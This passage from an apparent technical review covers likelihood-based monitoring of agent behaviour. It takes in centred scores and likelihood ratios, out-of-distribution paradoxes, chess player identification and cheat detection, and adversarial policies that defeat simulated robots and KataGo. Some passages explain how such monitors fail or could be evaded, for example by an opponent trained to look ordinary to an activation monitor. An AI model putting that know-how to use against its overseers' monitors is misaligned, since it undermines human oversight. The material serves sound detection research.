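The proof need not hold for a model fitted to recordings of the agent's play, because the model is not exactly the policy. If it takes the same inputs and fits well, it reproduces the policy in familiar situations and has the same limitation there. In unfamiliar situations, the model and the policy usually extrapolate differently, so the score can change. This change may alert the tester to an unfamiliar situation, but it comes from errors in the fitted model, and nobody can predict how large those errors will be.

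A more direct way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to model the action sequence alone, without the observations. Suppose 70% of normal shots go left and the keeper dives to the correct side with probability 0.9, so it dives left 66% of the time. A new kicker then shoots right nine times out of ten. The keeper follows the same policy but dives left only 18% of the time. Its average centred score is −0.32 under a reference that contains only the overall frequencies of its normal dives, and zero under its own policy.

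An action-only reference contains no information about whether an action suited the situation. If the keeper malfunctions and dives left 66% of the time regardless of the shot, it picks the correct side 56% of the time instead of 90%. The average score under the overall frequencies is still exactly zero, whereas under the keeper's original policy it is −0.74. The action-only reference also produces a false alarm when an ordinary kicker prefers the right. Its predictions are weaker too, with an entropy of 0.64 nats per dive, compared with 0.33 for a reference that includes the direction of the shot.

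*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) measures the effect of a milder omission, leaving out information about time. It compares two matching networks trained to predict human moves from 1.8 billion positions played on Lichess, a free online chess platform. One network received the players' remaining time and recent pace as well as the board, while the other received only the board and the players' ratings. Over all positions, the first predicted 56.2% of moves correctly and the second 55.5%. When the player had less than 5% of the starting time left, the gap grew to 2.5 percentage points.

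The network without the clock also underestimated how often humans blunder when short of time. In a sample of positions from such situations, the blunder rate was 11.6% for humans, 11.4% for moves drawn from the network with the clock, and 9.5% for moves drawn from the network without it. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time left, its rate fell to 9.0% on the same positions. A tester who used the clockless network as a reference would find honest players suspiciously weak whenever they were short of time. The tester would also be slower to notice a player whose moves did not get worse under time pressure, which can be a sign of help from a computer.

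### One player or many: the example of chess

Chess is also the best-documented case of choosing between an individual and a population as the reference. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested every network on every band, leaving out each player's first five moves and any move made with under 30 seconds left.

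Each Maia network did best on players close to its own rating band, where it predicted between 51% and 53% of moves. The chess engines Leela and Stockfish, which play far better than any of these people, predicted at most 46% and 41%. Distance from the best move is therefore a poor measure of whether a human move is normal. Any two of the Maia networks compared chose the same move in 65 to 79% of positions, so a single game is weak evidence of which band a player belongs to. Newer population models predict more moves. The model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) predicted 57.1%, against a previous best of 55.9%.

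*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) modelled individuals by continuing to train the Maia network for the 1900 rating band separately on the games of each of 400 players. The personal networks predicted their own players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best-matching Maia network did. The results were much the same on games from a later month, so the players' habits were fairly stable.

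Evidence accumulates with every move, so a difference of a few percentage points matters. For moves after the opening, McIlroy-Young and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.95 for the personal networks and 2.15 for Maia. Perplexity is normally the exponential of the average surprise, but these figures may be the average surprises themselves, because the one for openings is 0.92 and a perplexity can't be below 1. Either way, the average surprise is lower under the personal networks by between 0.1 and 0.2 nats per move. Over 100 moves this adds up to at least about 10 nats, which makes the moves more than ten thousand times as probable under the personal networks.

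They then tried to identify who had played a set of games by running all 400 personal networks on those games and picking the one that predicted the most moves correctly. Random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time.

| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Much of the success with few games comes from the openings, which players memorise and repeat. The players' mistakes were just as revealing, and the method identified 98.9% of players using only their blunders from 100 games. The nine Maia networks could at best sort the games by rating, because all players in a rating band share the same network. A simple classifier that used only the size of each player's errors, which mostly reflects strength, never exceeded 1.4% accuracy.

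However, a network trained to compare whole games can identify players more accurately than a model of action probabilities. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to represent games as points, with games by the same person close together. On the same 400 players, with the first 15 moves of each game removed, the network identified 95% from 100 games, against 55% for the personal networks. It picked the right person out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, but among 2,157 high-ranking players only 31% of the time. The paper also split one player's games with White by first move, king's pawn or queen's pawn, and found that the two halves were on average as far apart as the games of two different people. If a player's own past is the reference, taking up a new opening could therefore make them look like someone else.

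The other practical difficulty is that a personal model needs a lot of data. With 1,000 games from a player, the personal networks predicted 49.7% of moves and the best-matching Maia network 52.7%, presumably because the personal networks had overfitted. The personal networks did better from about 5,000 games, but fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). That paper's method starts from the model of a well-documented player with a similar style and adjusts it, which raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with only 20 games. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) shares most of the network between players and gives each of 47,864 people a short list of personal numbers. This raised accuracy from 54.4% for the shared model to 59.0%, and the method matched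 100 games to the right person 94.4% of the time. *Matilda* (2026) likewise models a person's play as a deviation from what is usual at that rating. In practice, then, when there are few recordings of a player, a good reference for that player's behaviour will be mostly a model of other players.

The choice of reference matters when detecting cheating in chess. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) describe the international chess federation's standard method, which compares how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice with the rate expected at that playing strength. The expected rate comes from a population of players, and the method ignores the order of moves within a game. Turk and Polson propose comparing a player's recent games with the same player's earlier ones, and they also track whether accuracy rises just after positions become difficult. In simulations,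 their order-sensitive test caught cheats who used an engine only on the hardest positions and kept their match rate unchanged. The simulations can't settle which reference is better for real players. Comparing players with their own history can miss someone who has cheated from the start, and it can wrongly flag a young player who improves quickly.

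## What it means when a score changes sign

People say that a score has "flipped" in at least four different situations. A raw log-density can turn positive because the units of the commands changed. A centred score can turn positive because the agent has become more predictable. A likelihood ratio can turn negative because another agent's model fits the actions better than the agent's own does. Finally, a detector can rank data wrongly, giving unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data, even if no score changes sign. Most of the research concerns wrong rankings of images, so its findings may not all apply to actions.

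### Units and descriptions

Suppose a robot hand misses its target by an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 metres. Under that same bell curve, the average log-density of the errors is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)=+1.58.$$

If an engineer logs the same errors in centimetres, the standard deviation becomes 5 and the average becomes −3.03, although the hand moves exactly as before. The recorded numbers are 100 times larger, so every density is 100 times smaller and the average falls by ln 100 = 4.61. This shift applies once for each dimension, so recording a 20-joint robot's angles in degrees instead of radians lowers the raw score by 81 nats per step.

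For continuous commands, the sign of a raw score is not informative, and a threshold that works in one unit does not work in another. Discrete actions have probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so a positive raw score indicates a programming error. The effect of changing units cancels in both the likelihood ratio and the centred score.

Changing how the log describes an action can distort scores more than changing a unit. Wenger and colleagues describe each motion of a swarm robot by its direction and length, because an earlier version of their network had trouble estimating both. This multiplies the density of each motion by its length, compared with a description in x and y coordinates, so a motion of 1 millimetre loses 4.6 nats relative to one of 10 centimetres. They also write the direction as two numbers, so three numbers describe a two-dimensional motion. These triples all lie on a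 surface in three-dimensional space, and a density fitted in that space can grow without limit near the surface.

The likelihood ratio cancels a change of this kind because the same factor multiplies both densities. The centred score still changes, because the correction differs from one motion to the next and the entropy term cancels only its average.

### When the centred score changes sign

If an agent draws its actions from p, its average log-likelihood under the reference q is −KL(p‖q) − H(p). Adding the reference's entropy gives the mean of the centred score in one situation:

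$$\mathbb{E}[C]=H(q)-H(p)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so the average score can be positive only if the agent has lower entropy than the reference q, meaning it is less random. With the three-action reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an agent that always takes the most likely action scores 0.80 − 0 − 0.36 = +0.45, the highest average possible. But an agent that is less random than q can still have a negative average. For example, an agent that always takes the third action also has zero entropy, but its KL divergence is 2.30, so it scores −1.50.

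A jammed program that repeats its most probable action gets a positive score, as do an agent whose engineers have turned off random sampling and an agent that has improved. Suppose the top action is correct and further training raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.9, leaving 0.07 and 0.03 for the other two. The average score is then +0.30. To tell the improved agent from the jammed program, a tester can look at situations where a different action is the usual choice. The improved agent should switch to that action, while the jammed program will keep repeating the old action and score far below zero.

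The mean score can also be zero when the policy differs from q. The policy (0.771, 0, 0.229), for example, averages zero because its lower entropy offsets its KL divergence from q. The mean depends on p only through a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so for three actions the policies that average zero form a line. The line runs from this policy through q to (0.645, 0.355, 0), which never takes the third action. Counting how often the agent takes each action quickly reveals such policies. If a normal agent takes the second action a fifth of the time, the chance that it never does so in 100 independent actions is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

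Deviations can also cancel across episodes. An agent that always takes the top action in 58% of its episodes and acts completely at random in the other 42% has an overall average close to zero, though very few of its individual episodes do. A score that drifts from negative to positive also passes through zero, and a tester who measured it then would record the agent as normal.

Continuous commands behave in much the same way. Let q be a bell curve with standard deviation σ for one joint, and let the agent's commands have standard deviation s and a mean that is m away from the centre of q. The average centred score is

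$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{s^2+m^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the spread halves and the mean doesn't change, the joint's score is +0.375 per step. If the joint's command stays fixed at exactly one standard deviation from the centre, s is zero and m equals σ, so the score is zero at every step, even though the KL divergence is infinite.

The average score can be negative because the actions are unlikely under the model q or because q is overconfident, and it can be positive because q is too flat. Scoring new recordings of normal behaviour shows whether q is overconfident or too flat.

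### When the likelihood ratio changes sign

A tester with one model of the agent's own normal play and one of somebody else's can subtract the two log-likelihoods:

$$R=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln q_{\text{own}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln q_{\text{other}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

Each of the two averages contains the same term −H(p), which the subtraction removes. For behaviour p in one situation, this leaves

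$$\mathbb{E}[R]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{other}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{own}}).$$

The average ratio is positive when p is closer in KL divergence to the agent's own model and negative when p is closer to the other model, but p may be far from both. Suppose own = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), other = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the agent now follows p = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Neither model describes this agent, which takes the second action 80% of the time, while the models give that action probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The KL divergence of p is 0.91 from the agent's own model and 0.55 from the other, so the ratio averages −0.36.

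Even so, the ratio's expected total over 100 actions is −36, which makes the log about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as probable under the other agent's model. Anyone who assumed that one of the two agents produced the log would conclude that the other agent did. The two centred scores prevent this mistake. They average −0.75 under the agent's own model and −0.16 under the other agent's. After 100 independent actions, these averages are about 11 and 4.5 standard errors below zero, so a tester would reject both models.

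Tampering can lower the ratio without making it negative, so zero is not a special threshold for detecting tampering either. When the agent behaves normally, the ratio averages KL(own‖other), which is +0.63 here. If the other agent secretly takes over a random third of the actions, the average falls to +0.20, which is more than four standard errors below normal after 100 actions. A ratio near zero can mean that both agents share the work about equally, that a third behaviour is about equally far from both models, or that the two models agree in the situations that came up.

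A negative ratio can also come from a badly fitted model of the agent's own play. For the chess networks trained on only 1,000 of a player's games, the ratio against the general network would probably be negative even for honest games.

### When unfamiliar pictures look more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) made the house-number puzzle widely known in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and it gave pictures of house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs it was trained on. They report the results in bits per dimension, the average surprise for each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture, measured with base-2 logarithms. Lower values mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over a whole picture, that gap makes the density of a typical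 house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical photograph.

The same thing happened with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. New clothing pictures averaged 2.96 bits per dimension and handwritten digits 1.83. The whole distribution of digits was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd pictures did not cause the difference. Two other types of network gave the same ordering, the gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained networks left it nearly unchanged. But the effect ran in only one direction, and a network trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as it should. Blank pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

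Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the ordering to variance. Pictures of house numbers have about the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside of" the wider distribution. The same effect appears in the formula for a single joint, where a narrower bell curve with the same centre scores above zero. To check this explanation, they moved the colours in both sets towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose for both. Their derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted type of flow, but the effect also appeared in networks outside that type.

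Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give the more general explanation. For familiar data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model q, the difference between the average log-likelihoods is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ln q]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln q]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

If the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy, the difference can be negative even for a perfect model. With a perfect model, P equals q, and the ranking reverses exactly when Q has a positive centred score. The formula concerns averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that individual cases usually show the same reversal. If the gap between the averages is four times the standard deviation of the difference between a random pair, at least 94% of pairs are in the wrong order.

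*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) addresses why such a model never generates an image of a house number. The density around such an image can be very high even though the region is so thin that it holds almost no probability. Simple data occupy thin regions because they vary in fewer directions, which would explain why the effect runs only one way.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's objection that a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability also applies to the entropy explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept the objection and conclude that errors in the fitted models may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, answer that adding even the slightest bell-curve noise to either dataset would make the two overlap. That is formally correct, but the density in the overlap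 could still be tiny.

The choice of model matters. Kim and Yoon used a different flow, ResFlow, and its plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.88 on clothing against digits. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used an autoregressive network, which predicts a picture one pixel at a time, and found an AUROC of 0.09 on the same two sets. The entropy of the pictures is the same in both experiments, so it can't explain the difference.

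### A perfect density is still not enough

Le Lan and Dinh argue more broadly that the same event can be recorded in many equivalent ways, and that a verdict of "abnormal" should not depend on which one the engineer picked. Density does depend on that choice, because it falls where a new description spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" proves that for practically any continuous density p and any positive score function s, some reversible change of description makes the new density equal to s. The construction stretches one coordinate by a factor of p/s at each point and leaves the others alone, so the density there becomes p divided by p/s, which is s. Such a change can make every rare point dense and every common point sparse without losing any information. It can also make the density the same everywhere,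 in which case neither a low-likelihood test nor a typicality test flags anything.

Requiring the overall distribution to stay the same does not help either. For data with two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of one normal and one abnormal point without changing the overall distribution.

Many robot policies draw an unbounded number u from a bell curve and then squash it into the range from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before squashing, a command of zero has the highest density, about six times that of u = ±1.9. After squashing, those two values become ±0.96 and have the highest density, nearly twice that of zero. An idle joint can therefore count as the most normal behaviour or as slightly unusual, depending on whether the log records the density before or after squashing.

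Discrete actions can't be stretched, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories plays a similar role. In the toy goalkeeper example, normal keepers dive left with probability 0.5 and take each of the other two actions with probability 0.25. A keeper that always dives left has a centred score of +0.35. If the log distinguishes high from low left dives and normal keepers choose equally between them, all four actions have probability 0.25. Every action then has a centred score of exactly zero, so the score is the same however a keeper behaves.

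The argument shows that no density test can be right under every description of the actions. A test can still work well under a sensible description, and engineers don't design a robot's log to defeat its monitor. But choosing a description means assuming which actions are alike, so an engineer should choose it deliberately.

### Three repairs and their side effects

The typicality test fixes many of the reversals, but it fails when the familiar and incoming data have similar likelihoods, as with the celebrity photographs. It also failed when Nalisnick and colleagues trained an autoregressive network on clothing pictures and tested it on batches of 25 pictures of printed letters. The test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, compared with the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem observe that the test corrects for the entropy of the familiar data but not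 for that of the incoming data.

The likelihood ratio removes the incoming data's entropy. Ren and colleagues trained a second model of the same kind on corrupted data, typically with 10 to 20% of the values replaced at random. The corrupted data keep broad features, such as how much of a picture is black, but lose fine structure. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's should then leave only what is specific to the familiar data. Using the ratio instead of the likelihood alone raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 when clothing was familiar and digits were not, and from 0.095 to 0.930 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and house numbers were not. The ratios of the digits clustered around zero, while those of the clothing were mostly positive. In that test, a ratio near zero indicated unfamiliar data, and flagging only negative ratios would have missed many of the digits.

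Ren and colleagues' experiment on bacterial DNA is closer to a log of actions than their experiment on pictures, because each case is a sequence of 250 symbols from an alphabet of four. They trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies between bacteria for reasons that have little to do with whether a class is new. The likelihood ratio depended much less on that share and reached 0.755, still far below the results for pictures. Ren and colleagues also tuned the corruption on other unfamiliar data, so using the method requires some idea of what the abnormal cases will be like. Where no such data exist, they suggest using simulated cases.

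*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) replaces the second network with a standard image compressor and uses how much it shrinks each picture. Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios more promising because the effect of how the data are described cancels out, but they add that the second model amounts to an explicit guess about the anomalies.

Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on ten pairs of image datasets, using the same flow throughout. This is a selection of the AUROCs, and CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs.

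| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Plain likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

Each repair introduces a reversal that plain likelihood did not have. The table also shows why one can't simply reverse the detector after finding an AUROC of 0.03. The reversed detector would have an AUROC of 0.97 on that pair but 0.003 on the opposite one.

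Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each incoming picture before scoring it, and adds more if the picture is unlike the familiar ones. It measures likeness with a separate network trained on a large general collection of photographs. The method scored above 0.92 on all ten pairs. However, the likeness alone did as well or better on almost every pair, and the method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise instead of the picture. On these pairs, nearly all the useful information came from the separate network. When Kim and Yoon replaced the likeness with a deliberately weak signal, the flow did raise the AUROC, from about 0.76 to about 0.8.

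Recent work has not settled the problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that most repairs still reduce a model to one or a few numbers, and proposes comparing batches of data by the likelihoods at every node inside the model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider flows and diffusion models poorly suited to principled detection, though they mainly criticise methods based on classifiers. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a detector based on its internal features had an AUROC of only 0.537 for pictures of dogs, because its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. Training likewise gives a policy network no reason to represent differences that don't affect which action is best.

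### What carries over to actions

Some of the problems with scoring images shouldn't affect action scores. A model q(a | s) takes the situation as given, so a bland camera image doesn't in itself raise the likelihood of an action. That problem arises only if the tester also scores the observations.

The number of dimensions also matters. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular data sets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one, a set of yeast data, where it was 0.47 and most of the 13 other detectors were also below 0.5. On average the flow beat all 13, and its plain likelihood did better than the typicality test. Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension by compressing pictures to fewer numbers. With CelebA as the familiar set and house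 numbers as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC rose from 0.12 with 1,024 numbers to 0.47 with 30. With the two sets swapped, where detection had already worked, it fell from 0.998 to 0.95.

A single command to a 20-joint robot is about as small as a row in one of these tables, which is encouraging. But a score over 100 steps covers 2,000 numbers, and an agent that is too predictable at one step is often too predictable at the next, so a longer log has an effect similar to higher dimension. For example, a detector that treats low likelihood as suspicious gets worse with more data when the agent always chooses the top action under (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its AUROC against a normal agent falls from 0.35 with one action to 0.014 with ten, because a normal agent almost always takes at least one less likely action in ten and so looks more suspicious.

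A ratio against a corrupted model would not help here. Replacing a fifth of the normal actions with one of the other two at random changes the frequencies to (0.59, 0.24, 0.17). A normal agent then has an average ratio of +0.03 and the jammed agent +0.17, so the jammed agent still looks more normal, because its behaviour is less like the corrupted data than normal behaviour is. A test that measures absolute deviation from a clean profile does detect the jammed agent.

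Action logs probably have a problem very similar to the one the letters G and C cause in DNA. Many agents spend most of their time on a default action such as waiting, and the share of waiting can dominate a raw score. If both models in a ratio predict the waiting equally well, its effect cancels out, and the score depends on the remaining actions. Using a ratio seems to be the most useful idea to borrow from the work on pictures and DNA, but it requires a second model that resembles the first in everything except what the tester wants to detect.

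### Reading a sign

| Score and sign | Possible causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-density, either sign | Units, number of joints, description of the command | Convert the units; use a centred score or a ratio |
| Raw log-probability above zero | Programming error, or a density in place of a probability | Add up the probabilities of all actions, which must give 1 |
| Centred score above zero | Jammed agent; random draws switched off; improved agent; reference too flat | Score fresh normal recordings; see whether actions still change with the situation; look at results |
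| Centred score near zero | Normal behaviour; deviations that cancel | Count each action; score episodes separately |
| Centred score below zero | Rare or random actions; overconfident reference | Score fresh normal recordings; compare the agent's entropy with the reference's |
| Ratio below zero | The other agent; a third behaviour closer to the other model; poor model of the agent's own play | Compute both centred scores; compute the ratio on fresh recordings of the agent |
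| Ratio near zero | Models that agree in these situations; a mixture of both agents; behaviour equally far from both | Compute the KL divergence between the models; compute the ratio for each episode |
| Unfamiliar cases rank as more normal (AUROC below 0.5) | Lower entropy of the unfamiliar cases; model error; description of the data; a sign error in the code | Confirm the sign convention; plot both sets of scores; try a two-sided test and a second type of model |

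## Agents facing adversarial opponents: simulated robots and Go

An opponent can exploit a frozen agent without making the agent's actions improbable, so a tester has to look for evidence in the agent's inputs or in what the network computes from them. In the experiment that began research on adversarial policies, Gleave and colleagues examined the network's computations.

### Beaten by an opponent that never stands up

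The victims, the frozen agents under attack, were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. Most of the experiment used three games between human-shaped robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained against one fixed victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

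The best of five adversaries for You Shall Not Pass won 86% of 1,000 games, while the normal blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The results in Sumo Humans were weaker. A robot that lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. A rule change may also have helped the adversary. In Bansal's version, a robot that fell before any contact got a tie, so the victims probably had less reason to learn to avoid such falls. Gleave and colleagues counted these falls as losses.

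Adversaries did much worse against four-legged sumo robots, which observe 15 numbers about their opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to confuse when the opponent controls more of their inputs. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found some support for this in a very simple pushing game. They found no successful adversary until they let the players send each other one of 50 signals, which added inputs without otherwise changing the game.

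### Fitting a model to the victim's activations

To see what happened inside the victims, Gleave and colleagues recorded their networks' activations for 20,000 time steps against each opponent. Two layers of the policy network produce 64 numbers each, and joining them gives a list x of 128 numbers per time step. They then took the lists from games against one normal opponent and fitted a mixture of 20 bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture:

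$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Each component has a weight w, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the 128 numbers vary together. The researchers also tried 5, 10, 40 and 80 components, and simpler matrices that treat the numbers as unrelated within each component. They compared these versions using the average log-likelihood of held-out play against the same opponent and a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Twenty components with full matrices did best for most victims.

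The last step was to compute the average log-likelihood of the victim's activations when it played other opponents: normal ones from other training runs, one that moved at random, and the adversary.

This calculation does not use the victim's actions, so the proof that a frozen policy's actions look normal under its own probabilities does not apply. An opponent that changes the network's inputs can change its activations and their average log-likelihood. Suppose one unit in the goalkeeper's network normally follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a strange kicker pushes it to 3. The log-density of that activation is 4.5 nats lower than at 0, even if the keeper's action probabilities do not change.

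The mixture is large, with about 168,000 parameters. Held-out data help to reveal overfitting, but here they came from games between the same two robots, so they could not show whether the model would also fit the victim's activations against other ordinary opponents.

### Low likelihood without much harm

The victim's activations were least likely against the adversary. They were only slightly more likely against the random opponent, even though it almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging the random opponent would probably have missed many of the adversary's games too. Flagging both is correct if the goal is to detect unfamiliar opponents, but flagging the random opponent is a false alarm if the goal is to detect that somebody is exploiting the victim.

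The false alarm over other normal opponents in Sumo Humans did not occur in Kick and Defend, where the victim's activations against such opponents were almost as likely as the held-out ones. The same comparison was not possible in You Shall Not Pass, because Bansal and colleagues released only one trained pair of robots for it. Fitting the mixture to activations from games against several normal opponents could prevent such false alarms, but some adversarial play might then also pass as normal.

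Gleave and colleagues report average log-likelihoods with confidence intervals, but no threshold, false-positive rate or AUROC. Clearly different averages do not guarantee a useful detector. With 20,000 independent steps per opponent, a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would be ten standard errors, but a detector judging single steps would have an AUROC of only 0.53, assuming bell curves of equal width. The real gaps may well have been much larger. In a two-dimensional map of one shootout victim's activations, those against the adversary were clearly separate from those against a normal opponent and more spread out than those against the random opponent.

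In another control, Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by influencing what the runner observed. They replaced the runner's view of the blocker's joints with fixed numbers from a typical starting position, so the runner could no longer tell what the blocker was doing. The masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary that had beaten the normal runner 86% of the time. Masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

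So the adversary did not win by physically obstructing the runner. Extra information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected performance, but this runner did far better when it could not observe the adversary. The control shows that observing the adversary caused the runner's losses. It leaves open whether the low likelihood of the runner's activations caused them, because the random opponent also produced unlikely activations and the runner nearly always beat it.

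### Is an adversarial opponent detectable?

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) cites this analysis as a test of whether adversarial policies are detectable, and explains why the test may have been easy. An adversarial image usually has to look almost the same as an ordinary one, but reinforcement learning researchers generally call an opponent adversarial if it makes the victim fail, however strange it looks. Casper and colleagues suggest that a subtle adversary would act much like a harmless agent or produce similar trajectories. The adversaries in the robot games had no incentive to be subtle. An opponent trained to avoid a monitor could produce much more ordinary activations and still win some games.

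An adversary can also win without relying so heavily on confusing its opponent. When Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. A runner might trip over such an obstacle even if its network were working normally, so detecting unusual activations seems less suited to this case.

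Training against more varied opponents can make successful adversaries harder to find. In Laser Tag, a game on a grid, Czempin and Gleave trained victims by self-play for 25 million steps. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start outperforming them, although some victims were much harder to beat than others. Adversaries needed more steps to outperform victims that had trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. In the pushing game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Czempin and Gleave did not test detection, but recordings of games against such a population would also give a monitor a wider range of normal play to compare against.

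### A premature pass in Go

The robots in these experiments were not especially skilled, so their failures might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, repeated the experiment with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network, trained by self-play, gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning. The program normally combines these with a search of possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked played like a top-100 European player without search, and that it played better than any human when given more than 128 visits.

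A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo's training and the experiment both used computer rules that count every stone left on the board as alive. A player who has surrounded a large area gets no points for the empty parts of it that still touch enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. So the player has to capture them before passing.

The first adversary left stones in KataGo's area. Playing without search, KataGo passed too early and lost in 247 of 250 games. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move in every game, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. Its score predictions were typically off by about 223 points, compared with 1.8 for the adversary's network (mean squared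 errors of 49,742 and 3.18).

A likelihood score would probably have missed KataGo's mistaken pass. Passing is sensible for a player with a safe lead of 134 points, and because KataGo was playing without search, the pass came directly from its own move probabilities. A reference fitted to human games might also have given the pass a normal score, because people usually agree to remove doomed stones at the end of a game. The fault was in the network's estimate of the position, and a score for actions does not measure that estimate.

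Wang and colleagues conjecture that the estimate was so wrong because the games were very different from KataGo's self-play games, but they did not measure how different the positions were. One way to test the idea would be to fit a model to KataGo's activations in self-play, as in the robot experiment. The adversary's network judged these positions accurately, so a neural network can at least learn to judge them.

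Simple scripted opponents provide indirect evidence for the conjecture. One played random legal moves as close to the edge as possible. As White, it won 45% of games against the same KataGo network without search, usually because of the bonus points that White gets for moving second. An earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game without search to this opponent and to one that played random moves anywhere. Strange play alone was therefore enough to defeat the earlier network, whereas strange opponents had almost never beaten the robots in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass. But even four visits of search made both networks much harder to beat.

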